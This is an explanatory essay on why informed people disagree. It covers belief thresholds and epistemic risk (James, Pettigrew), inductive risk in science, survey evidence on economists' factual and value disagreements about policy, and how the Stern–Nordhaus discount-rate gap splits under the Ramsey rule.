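A person also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to believe something. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had written that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people have two aims, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing will never be wrong but will miss every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound.

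Someone who suspends judgement takes a risk too. James called leaving a question open "itself a passional decision", one that people make with their feelings and will. He applied this only to questions that the intellect cannot settle, where a person cannot avoid choosing, the choice is momentous and both answers seem real possibilities.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), expresses the two aims in numbers. Suppose that a true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and suspending judgement is worth 0 either way. For someone whose credence in a claim is p, the expected value of believing it is

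p × R − (1 − p) × W

The expected value of believing a claim is pR − (1 − p)W, where p is the person's credence in the claim, R is how good a true belief is and W is how bad a false one is. This is greater than 0 when p is greater than W/(R + W). Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.65. One cares equally about truth and error, so R = W and the threshold is 0.5. Believing is worth 0.65R − 0.35R = 0.30R, so this person believes the claim. The other thinks a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, so W = 3R and the threshold is 0.75. Believing is worth 0.65R − 1.05R = −0.40R, so this person suspends judgement.

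These two people agree about how likely the claim is and disagree only about whether 65% is enough. One of them could not reasonably believe the claim while the other believed it was false, because that would require a threshold below 0.5, which means R is greater than W. Someone with that threshold would always gain by believing both a claim and its negation, since one of the two must be true and the total would be R − W.

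It is also unclear how anyone could find out a person's R and W. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz can make sense of such values only as a description of how readily someone forms beliefs on given evidence. If that is all they are, saying that two people believe different things because their values of W differ only redescribes the disagreement. To explain it, the priority would also have to show up elsewhere, for instance in how much trouble the person takes to avoid mistakes.

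### Whether the same evidence permits different credences

Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, makes the stronger claim that attitudes to risk can rationally affect credences themselves, by affecting which prior a person starts with. Before people have any evidence, they have no probabilities with which to calculate which prior is likely to be most accurate. Pettigrew proposes that they instead consider how accurate each prior would be in the best case, the worst case and any cases in between, and that rationality allows people to weight these cases differently.

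Suppose that people are choosing a credence c in a single claim, and that its inaccuracy is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. Someone who gives most of the weight to the worst case will choose 0.5, which is equally inaccurate either way. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 and the worst case 0.2 should choose either 0.8 or 0.2, which are equally good by those weights. If they all then learn something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and update by Bayes' rule, credences of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.75, about 0.92 and about 0.43.

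| Weight on the best case | Prior | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

The cautious person and the bold person with a prior of 0.8 end up with different credences because of their attitudes to risk. The two bold people have the same attitude to risk, yet their credences differ the most. Pettigrew accepts that anyone at all inclined to take risks has a range of permissible priors, so on this account some rational disagreement comes from neither evidence nor priorities.

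Roger White argued in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) that a body of evidence makes only one attitude to a claim rational. Suppose a juror knows the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and to believe the opposite. The juror could then take a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random, and the result would be as rational as a belief reached by careful thought. But a random pill is a bad way to find out whether someone is guilty, so White concluded that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs. If White is right, people with the same total evidence should have the same credences, and the common prior in Aumann's theorem is easier to defend.

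White's argument has little force against the two people with a credence of 0.65, since neither believes that the claim is false. It applies more directly to the people in the table. A defender of Pettigrew can say that each of them has a reason to refuse the pill. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, people always expect their own credence to be more accurate than any other. The person at 0.92 expects an inaccuracy of about 0.07 from keeping it and about 0.32 from switching to 0.43. This explains why people should not switch once they have a credence, but the starting point is still arbitrary, because this person had no better reason to choose 0.8 than 0.2.

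Pettigrew's account also permits too much. Schwarz imagines someone stranded on an island where the first seventeen birds they see are all green. They should then expect the next one to be green. But a cautious person who starts by treating every sequence of colours as equally likely will still think green, blue and red equally likely for the eighteenth bird. A bold person may even start with a prior that makes a blue bird likely after seventeen green ones. Babic (2025), reviewing the book, raises the similar case of someone whose prior in a wild conspiracy theory is so high that they still believe it after seeing the evidence. Pettigrew responds that acting on such a belief may be objectionable. Babic also doubts that people can choose their beliefs at all.

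People who cannot learn from seeing seventeen green birds are not reasonable in the ordinary sense. Even if we exclude them, there may still be several sensible priors, since these objections don't rule out all but one. The strongest reason to think so is that nobody has found a convincing way to choose a single prior. The claim that different attitudes to risk lead to different priors is a weaker reason.

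### Inductive risk

James was concerned with errors that are bad simply because they are errors, but a false conclusion can also do practical harm. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists have to take this harm into account. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

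As before, the threshold is the harm of wrongly accepting the hypothesis divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* contrasts emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go. If missing a heart attack were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should act on any probability above 1%. If convicting an innocent person were nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, juries should convict only above 90%.

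Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He added that one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for accepting a hypothesis could be right for all of them. On this view, a scientist's values need not affect the science.

Rudner's argument already contained an answer, which Douglas develops. To report a probability of 0.65, a scientist must judge the estimate reliable enough to report, and that judgment again depends on how much error is acceptable. Reporting the estimate's uncertainty only raises the same question about that figure. A follower of Jeffrey can reply that having a credence of 0.65 is different from accepting the claim that 0.65 is correct, just as someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without holding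 any theory about their own confidence. This reply seems right about ideal reasoners, whose credences follow from their priors and evidence.

Douglas's practical argument is harder to answer, because working scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. Epidemiologists, for example, often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to correct for it. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer could lead to unnecessary regulation, while not counting them could leave people exposed to a dangerous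 chemical. According to Douglas, an industry-sponsored re-reading led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

The dioxin case shows that experts can disagree about what is on a slide and that their choice has consequences, but not that different values produced the different counts. The pathologists may have had different ideas of what a tumour looks like, and they could in principle have recorded a probability for each slide. Economists have studied how much researchers' views affect their estimates in economics.

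In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas compares an expert with someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building, who should consider the danger of a needless panic and the danger of waiting too long. These dangers affect how sure the person needs to be, but they are not evidence of a fire, so Douglas is not saying that scientists may believe whatever suits them. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, report that philosophers now widely reject the ideal of keeping social and ethical values out of the assessment of evidence, although some still defend versions of it. They also note that inductive risk matters less as uncertainty shrinks.

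### Factual disagreements that rest on priorities

Suppose that two councillors, Adams and Baker, both think it 65% likely that the bypass would drain the wood. Adams thinks a false alarm would be three times as bad as a missed danger, and so would believe the claim only if it were at least 75% likely. Baker thinks the two mistakes equally bad, and so has a threshold of 50%. Baker tells the council that the road will drain the wood, and Adams says that nobody has shown this. They seem to disagree about the facts, but they give the same probability and differ only in their priorities. If cases like this are common, priorities explain more disagreement than people's statements suggest.

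But the same example makes it harder to say how much disagreement is due to priorities. If an ecologist's survey raised both credences to 0.9, Adams would also accept that the road would drain the wood. New evidence would then have ended a disagreement that came from priorities, so evidence can settle a dispute that is not purely factual. This dispute would also have ended if Adams had come to fear the two mistakes equally, so there is no single answer to how much of it was about facts.

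The priorities involved here concern how much proof to demand. When people say that reasonable people rank things differently, they usually mean things like woodland, journey time and cost. Adams and Baker might rank those in the same order and still demand different amounts of proof, so a ranking survey could make their disagreement look purely factual.

Jeffrey's advice helps here, even if it does not free science from values. If the councillors gave probabilities instead of verdicts, they would find that they agreed about the wood, and they could then discuss how bad each kind of mistake would be. The advice would be less useful to Kuhn's astronomers or to people with different priors. They would report different probabilities, and would have to explain how they reached them before anyone could tell whether they differed in their evidence, their priorities or their priors.

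## What surveys of economists found

Economists are a useful group for studying the causes of disagreement because they argue about policy in public and can state many of their factual beliefs as numbers, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. Researchers can therefore ask them separately what they expect a policy to do, what they value, and whether they support it.

### Friedman's claim

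Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1966) separates positive economics, which predicts what will happen, from normative economics, which is about what ought to happen. Friedman accepted that people can agree about a law's consequences and still disagree about the law. But he judged that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mostly because they predicted different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove these disagreements, unlike differences in basic values, "differences about which men can ultimately only fight".

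Milton Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a minimum wage would reduce poverty by raising low pay, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work or into worse jobs. He saw the same pattern in disputes about trade unions, price controls and tariffs. He thought even the choice between socialism and private enterprise depended largely on how much cheaper production becomes as firms grow.

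Friedman supported the claim with examples and described it as factual, to be accepted or rejected on the evidence. If he was right, economists' estimates of a policy's effects should largely explain their views on it, and their values should explain little more.

The minimum-wage dispute continues after seventy years of research. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, each side can now cite its own studies. This doesn't refute Friedman, since people who rely on different studies have not yet agreed on the facts.

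### The 1996 survey of labour and public economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested the claim directly. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at the American universities with the 40 leading economics departments. They received replies from 65 labour economists, a response rate of 39%, and from 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending, a rate of 66%. The questionnaires covered three main subjects:

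- **Policies.** Respondents marked a line running from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100). The labour economists judged six proposals, including a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. The public economists judged seven, including an extra 25 cents a gallon on the gasoline tax.
- **Estimates.** Respondents gave their best estimates of economic quantities, such as the percentage change in teenage employment if the minimum wage rose by 10%. For most quantities they also gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true figure.
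- **Values.** Respondents marked four more lines. These asked whether the federal government should redistribute more or less income than it did, whether it should do so if redistribution had no economic cost, whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency, and whether it should give more weight to individual or to social responsibility.

The economists disagreed widely about policy. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, would have been 28.9 if answers had been spread evenly along the whole line. The median standard deviation across the proposals was 28.5 for the labour economists and 29.3 for the public economists. The gasoline tax was the only proposal on which at least three-quarters of respondents took the same side.

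Fuchs and colleagues then measured how closely economists' policy answers were related to their values and to their estimates. They used correlations, which here run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, ignoring direction. The median correlation between a value answer and a policy answer was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists. The median between an estimate and a policy answer was only 0.18 and 0.13, respectively. Many of the pairs of estimates and policy answers had no reason to be related, such as the effect of job training on earnings and the merits of a higher minimum wage. But when the researchers kept only the pairs that economic theory connects, the medians barely rose, to 0.19 and 0.15.

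### The minimum wage and the exceptions

For each proposal, Fuchs and colleagues also used a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one answer from others, to calculate how much of the variation in support they could account for. They combined the four value answers into a single score from right to left, then predicted support from this score alone, from the relevant estimates alone, and from both together. The share of variation accounted for ranges from 0%, when the information doesn't improve the prediction, to 100%, when it predicts every answer exactly.

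| Proposal | Relevant estimate | Values alone | Estimate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Teenage jobs lost | 51% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Raise the gasoline tax | How far a higher price cuts demand | 21% | 0.5% | 23% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | Share of the pay gap between men and women due to discrimination | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | Several, including how much the accounts add to national saving | 19% | 18% | 31% |
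| Fund schools more from states than from localities | Effect on test scores | 11% | 24% | 27% |

On the minimum wage, Friedman's own example, the labour economists did disagree about the facts. The median respondent thought that a 10% rise would cut teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no loss to 3%. But the economists' estimates hardly helped to predict whether they supported the rise, while their values helped a great deal. Fuchs and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that labour economists may care more about how the minimum wage distributes income than about how many jobs it eliminates.

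Another possible explanation is more favourable to Friedman. He thought people disagreed about whether a minimum wage reduces poverty, which depends not only on teenage jobs but also on how many low-paid workers live in poor households and how long those who lose a job stay out of work. The survey had no questions about these other factors. Two labour economists could both expect a 1% fall in teenage employment and still disagree about what happens to the poor.

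*Is there consensus among American labor economists?* (Whaples, 1996) reported a different result from another survey, in which labour economists who expected larger job losses were less likely to support a higher minimum wage. Fuchs and colleagues reply that Whaples did not control for differences in values. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their own survey, job-loss estimates predicted little about support even when they left values out. Their sample may have been too small to detect the relationship. Job-loss estimates explained 2.5% of the variation in support among their 64 respondents, which is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 15%. A share that large would be worth noticing, but it would still be well below the share that values explained.

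School funding was the clearest exception. Among economists with the same value score, support was about 2.4 points higher for each additional percentage point they expected state funding to add to test scores. Once the researchers accounted for these expectations, values no longer made a statistically reliable difference. This is the pattern Friedman expected.

This result is odd, though, because few studies of the question existed and they conflicted. Fuchs and colleagues could not tell how respondents had formed their estimates, and some economists may have guessed that a policy they already liked would raise test scores. The table gives slight evidence of this. The separate shares for values and the estimate add up to 35%, but together the two account for only 27%, so they overlap. Economists further to the left tended to expect better results from state funding, but the survey can't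 show whether their values shaped their expectations or the other way round.

Affirmative action fell between the two. The typical labour economist attributed about a fifth of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination by employers. Among economists with the same value score, those who put the figure ten percentage points higher were about 5.5 points less favourable to ending the programme. The estimate clearly mattered, but values accounted for more of the differences in support. Values alone explained support better than estimates alone on nine of the thirteen proposals. Among the other four, the relevant estimates taken together had a statistically reliable connection with support only for school funding, but single estimates mattered on two of the remaining three. For example, economists who thought that Americans would save more without Social Security, the public pension system,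 were more likely to favour mandatory saving accounts.

### Reasons to doubt the result

Fuchs and colleagues themselves worried that respondents may have read the same question differently. The researchers had thought that asking what share of household wealth the richest 1% held was a plain factual question. Respondents later told them it was ambiguous, since some would count pensions as wealth and others wouldn't. Such confusion adds random noise to the estimates, which makes any real connection between them and policy views look weaker. The value score is less affected because it combines four closely related answers, so some of the noise cancels out.

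In one case the researchers could estimate the size of this noise. When they asked how men's working hours respond to wages, respondents could have been thinking of hours per week, weeks per year or whether a man works at all. Published estimates differ across these meanings, but those differences account for less than a fifth of the variation in the answers. If the job-loss question was about as noisy, removing the noise would raise the share for the minimum wage from 2.5% to about 3%. The noise would have to be far greater than that for Friedman's claim to hold.

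A more serious doubt is whether the value questions measured values. Someone who believes that taxes and benefits strongly discourage work may give equity a low score because they think pursuing it would greatly reduce output. Their answer would then express a factual belief. In a footnote to *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, the working-paper version of the study, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) conceded that these answers could also be called "meta" policy preferences. If so, it is no surprise that they predict views on particular policies.

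The published paper tests whether value answers were only summaries of policy views. The researchers reasoned that, if so, value answers would not correlate with policy views, or with one another, much more strongly than policy views correlate among themselves. In fact they did. The median correlation between two value answers was 0.71, compared with 0.39 between two policy answers for labour economists and 0.20 for public economists.

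The test is weaker than it looks. A summary of many answers normally correlates with each answer better than the answers correlate with each other, because averaging cancels out their individual quirks. If a large set of answers all correlate with one another at 0.39, their average correlates with each at about 0.62, the square root of 0.39. If they correlate at 0.20, their average correlates with each at about 0.45. The correlations that Fuchs and colleagues found between values and policies, 0.53 and 0.35, are no higher than these, so they could be expected if the value questions were general policy questions.

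Respondents had to say whether government should redistribute more than "at present", and whether policy should give equity more weight than "it now does". Two economists with the same priorities would answer differently if they disagreed about how much weight equity already receives. Telling respondents to assume that redistribution has no economic cost raised support for it by an average of about 12 points among labour economists and 16 among public economists. Their answers to the ordinary question therefore depended partly on their factual beliefs about what redistribution costs, as well as on how much they minded the cost.

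In the regressions, values and estimates together accounted for an average of 38% of the variation in labour economists' policy views and 27% in public economists', leaving most of the disagreement unexplained. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that they may have asked about too few economic quantities, or that respondents imagined different laws when they read the same short proposal. In either case, the missing differences would be in factual belief. Researchers can ask about every term when economists have a formula for the answer, as they do for the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, but nobody has such a formula for affirmative action.

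In the survey, economists' broad political outlook predicted their policy views much better than the estimates they were asked to give. This is good evidence against the simple form of Friedman's claim, that most policy disputes stem from disputes about economic effects. It is weaker evidence that they stem from different priorities, because the survey's measure of political outlook probably also reflects beliefs about how the economy works.

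### Agreement about effects and disagreement about policy

Other surveys avoid the problem of measuring values by comparing how far economists agree about facts with how far they agree about policy. In *Economics, Values, and Health Care Reform*, Fuchs (1996) surveyed 50 leading health economists. He measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the group divides evenly. The average was 0.52 for questions about what determines health and health spending, and 0.77 for questions about policy. For a question with two possible answers, these correspond to splits of about 88 to 12 and 77 to 23. The little disagreement about facts seemed to explain none of the disagreement about policy.

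A later survey of American health economists, *Health Economists' Views of Health Policy* (Morrisey and Cawley, 2008), also found wide agreement on factual issues and considerable disagreement on those that depend on values. Respondents were most divided over whether the United States should adopt compulsory health insurance for everyone on the Canadian model: 22% strongly agreed, 25% agreed, 21% disagreed and 22% strongly disagreed. But in *UK and US Health Economics* (1998), a British replication of Fuchs's work, health economists agreed less than the Americans about facts and more about policy. They may have had similar priorities because they had all grown used to a tax-funded health service, or the proposals may have been less contentious in Britain.

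*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) seems to contradict the finding that economists disagree widely. It studied a panel of 41 prominent economists whom the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly asks whether they agree with statements about economic questions. Across 80 statements, only 6% of the answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 statements nobody contradicted it. These figures treat "uncertain", which made up about a quarter of the answers, as compatible with either side. If every answer that differed from the most common one counts as disagreement, the figure rises to 30%.

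The economists agreed much more where there was more research. Statements with a large academic literature drew roughly 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers than statements with none, and 7 or 8 points fewer answers that contradicted the majority. The most divisive statement was a prediction that cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports of goods. It had little research behind it and no obvious connection with left or right.

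Gordon and Dahl also looked for rival camps. Economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree with one another than with anyone else. The researchers also used statistical methods that search for clusters of similar people, and found none of any size. For statements where distribution or market failure might matter, they marked which answer fitted the free-market tradition associated with Chicago, and checked whether some panellists consistently gave it and others consistently rejected it. The answers looked as they would if, on each statement, every panellist had been equally likely to give the free-market answer.

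In *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, the economist Dan Klein objects that the panel was hand-picked and that its questions are often uncontroversial. In 2010, he and two colleagues surveyed 299 economics professors about seventeen reforms, each of which would increase government activity or restrict individual liberty. By his count, the professors came close to consensus on perhaps four: international trade, immigration, prostitution and abortion. On many of the others, the average answers of professors who voted Democratic and those who voted Republican were far apart.

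Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Fuchs and colleagues asked whether governments should take particular actions, as did Klein. The Booth panel often judged predictions, such as the one about fracking. The American health economists also agreed more about effects than about policy. But Gordon and Dahl found little sign of such a contrast in their own data. Panellists were about two percentage points more likely to contradict the majority when a statement depended on how well markets work, and questions of distribution made no reliable difference.

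Values can also be expected to explain a larger share of disagreement where the evidence is good, because economists who accept roughly the same figure no longer disagree about it. In the 1996 survey, the middle half of the labour economists put the effect of unions on wages between 10% and 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who had spent years working out why different studies gave different answers. On most other quantities, the respondents disagreed much more and were overconfident. For the typical question, 41% of the labour economists' "95% sure" ranges, and 34% of the public economists', did not include the group's average estimate.

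Agreement among economists may have grown since 1996. *Shifting Perspectives* (Kosnik, Whitehead and Haab, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found growing consensus in recent decades, particularly on fiscal and macroeconomic questions. The paper's own survey, from October 2023, covered 192 environmental economists. At least two-thirds gave the same answer to 44% of the questions, and more than half did so on 69%. Of those surveyed, 97% rejected the idea that unregulated markets provide the best amount of public goods, and 73% rejected the idea that free markets, property rights and lawsuits are the best tools for protecting the environment.

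Shared values might account for some of this agreement. Of the respondents, 77% called themselves liberal to some degree, up from 60% in a comparable 2012 survey, and fewer than 4% leaned conservative. Only 16% of the association's members gave usable replies, so those with strong views may be over-represented. Respondents still disagreed about how population growth affects the environment, which is largely a factual question, and about how to spend the revenue from environmental taxes, where priorities matter more.

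### Whether values shape estimates

Friedman himself warned that both laymen and experts are tempted to fit their factual conclusions to what they already want. If they do, the surveys understate the role of values, because values would cause some of the differences in estimates.

The 1996 survey contains slight evidence that economists' values and estimates are linked. The median correlation between a value answer and an estimate was 0.18 for labour economists and 0.15 for public economists. These figures are small, but 30% of the correlations for labour economists and 18% for public economists were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Fuchs and colleagues point out that economists' values may affect their estimates, or their estimates may affect their attitudes to redistribution.

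One way to separate these is to record people's policy preferences first and then give them all the same evidence to analyse. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses data of this kind from an earlier experiment, in which 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, worked in 71 teams. The researchers first said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams then used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits.

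The teams produced 1,253 estimates, each giving the change in support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The middle 80% of estimates ranged from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 8.5 points higher than those of the anti-immigration teams. If ideology made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

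The teams could get different answers without falsifying anything because they had to decide, for example, whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year, and whether to include every country. Five such choices together accounted for 68% of the gap. They resemble the judgements that open scientific work to inductive risk, and each was defensible. However, other participants who reviewed the designs without seeing the results gave the moderate teams the highest ratings.

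Borjas and Breznau list several weaknesses. The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between them may explain the gap. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views. The experiment's designers did not set out to study ideology.

The gap also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the pro-immigration teams' average estimate was only about 3 points higher than that of the anti-immigration teams. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the larger gap is an artefact of how Borjas and Breznau coded the researchers' disciplines. The adjustment compares teams only with others in the same category, so the few teams that were alone in their category could not affect the result. Auspurg and Brüderl say that this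 effectively removed 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, an online summary of their comment, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In the original paper they ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient test of significance. Both pairs of researchers have tried many analyses of the same data, and they still disagree, mainly about which analyses are reasonable. The evidence that ideology affected the estimates will remain weak until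 someone repeats the experiment with more anti-immigration teams. A commenter on the online summary adds that it is unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want, since some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes.

Even if Borjas and Breznau are entirely right about the gap, ideology explains little of why informed teams with the same data and the same question reached very different factual conclusions. In Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, the teams' views on immigration, together with discipline, skill, experience and team size, accounted for about 7% of the variation in the estimates and left the other 93% unexplained.

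## A dispute taken apart term by term: the discount rate

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba could not explain most of economists' disagreement about policy, perhaps because they had not asked about every relevant fact. In the dispute over how much to spend now to prevent climate damage later, one formula includes the main sources of disagreement, so we can calculate how much each contributes.

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the UK government that called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first and larger ones later. He objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's recommendations depended on a near-zero *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. *Debating Climate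 Economics* (2019) gives the example of £100 lent at 3% interest, which becomes £103 in a year. At a discount rate of 3%, £103 next year is therefore worth £100 today.

Over a century, a small difference in the discount rate makes a large difference to what future damage is worth today. If we discount continuously, the reverse of earning interest that is added at every moment, $1,000 of damage a hundred years away is worth about $368 today at 1%, $135 at 2% and $50 at 3%. According to *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023), New York State raised its estimate of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 by using a 2% rate instead of 3%.

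### The Ramsey rule

The formula goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928 in a paper on how much a nation should save:

discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth of consumption)

*Pure time preference* is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less merely because they live later. At 1.5% a year, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts for about 22% of ours. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and thought the rate should be zero.

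The rest of the formula concerns how rich future people will be. If they have more money than we do, an extra dollar will do them less good. *Aversion to inequality* measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as people get richer. When it is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and when it is 2, a quarter as much. Growth of consumption determines how much richer future people will be.

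Stern put time preference at 0.1%, aversion to inequality at 1 and growth at 1.3%. After a century of such growth, people would be about 3.7 times as rich as we are, so a dollar would do them 0.273 times as much good. Time preference multiplies this by 0.905, which gives 0.247, so $1,000 of damage a century away is worth about $247 today. The formula gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%, which leads to the same answer.

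Nordhaus's 2007 model used a time preference of 1.5% a year, an elasticity of marginal utility of 2 and growth of 2% a year, which make a discount rate of 5.5%. After a century, people would be 7.4 times as rich, and an extra dollar would do them about one fifty-fifth as much good as it does people today. Time preference then reduces the value of that good to 22%, so the same $1,000 of damage is worth about $4 today.

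The growth term is a forecast, which events will confirm or refute. Economists usually treat the other two terms as priorities about how much future people count compared with us and how much the poor count compared with the rich.

### Dividing up the gap

The two discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. We can find how much each term contributes by starting with Stern's numbers and replacing them one at a time with Nordhaus's. Replacing time preference always adds 1.4 points. The formula multiplies aversion to inequality by growth, so the contributions of those two terms depend on which we replace first. Replacing aversion to inequality adds 1.3 points before we replace growth and 2.0 after. Replacing growth adds 0.7 points before we replace aversion to inequality and 1.4 after. The fairest division averages each term's contribution over the possible orders.

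| Term | Stern | Nordhaus | Share of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Growth of consumption | 1.3% | 2% | 1.05 |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% | 4.1 |
| Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $247 | $4 | |

The two value terms account for 3.05 of the 4.1 points, or about three quarters. Their share could be as low as 66% or as high as 83%, depending on the order in which the terms are changed.

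Better forecasts of growth would leave most of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus in place. If both accepted Stern's growth forecast, Nordhaus's rate would fall only to 4.1%, and he would value the damage at about $17, a fifteenth of Stern's figure. If both accepted Nordhaus's forecast, Stern's figure would be thirty times Nordhaus's. If they instead kept their own forecasts but shared the same value terms, Stern's figure would be only two to four times Nordhaus's, depending on whose values they shared.

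Although Nordhaus's discount rate is higher than Stern's, his higher aversion to inequality expresses more concern for the poor. It lowers the value of preventing future damage only because both men expect future people to be richer than we are, so spending on them now transfers money from the poorer to the richer. Someone who cares deeply about equality between generations might therefore want a low time preference, which favours action, and a high aversion to inequality, which counts against it.

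### Facts to observe or choices to make

Nordhaus chose 1.5% and 2 to make the formula match the return that investors earn on capital, rather than by asking how much future people ought to count. In a simple economy that saves the right amount, the Ramsey rule also gives the market rate of return, so an economist who observes the return and forecasts growth can work backwards to the value terms. Stern instead treated these terms as ethical choices.

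Working backwards from the rate of return cannot determine both time preference and aversion to inequality. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a time preference of 1.5% and an aversion to inequality of 2, but it also fits 3.5% and 1, or 0.1% and 2.7. Similarly, the householder's refusal to buy a flood barrier could reflect either a low probability of flooding or a small loss. If Nordhaus had used 0.1% and 2.7, his discount rate would have been the same, but his time preference would have matched Stern's. The two value terms would still have accounted for about two thirds of the gap between their discount rates, but the division between those terms depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

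The case for using market returns is that money spent on cutting emissions could be invested elsewhere. At 5.5%, $100 invested today would grow to about $24,500 in a century. If spending the $100 on cutting emissions would prevent only $1,000 of damage, future people would be much better off with the investment. But this assumes that somebody would invest the money, leave it alone for a hundred years and give it to the people who suffer the damage. Whether anybody would do so is a question of fact.

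Critics also ask whose priorities market returns reflect. People who will live a century from now cannot take part in today's markets. *Discounting Nordhaus*, which uses classical growth theory, argues that inferring society's values from market returns amounts to giving a public planner the preferences of the people who own capital.

Economists who want to use a market rate still have to choose which one. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites average worldwide returns after inflation, from 1900 to 2016, of about 1.8% on government bonds and 0.8% on short-term government bills. The $1,000 of damage is worth about $165 at the first rate and $449 at the second, both much closer to Stern's $247 than to Nordhaus's $4. Riskier investments have higher returns, partly because investors want a reward for bearing risk. The right rate for climate policy therefore depends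 on whether the policy would add to the risks society faces or reduce them, and economists disagree about that too. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but argued that economists are much less sure than people think about which interest rate to use.

One of the value terms can also contain a factual estimate. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for the chance that humanity will not survive to receive the benefits, and it implies a risk of about 10% over a century. Apart from that risk, he gave future people's wellbeing the same weight as ours.

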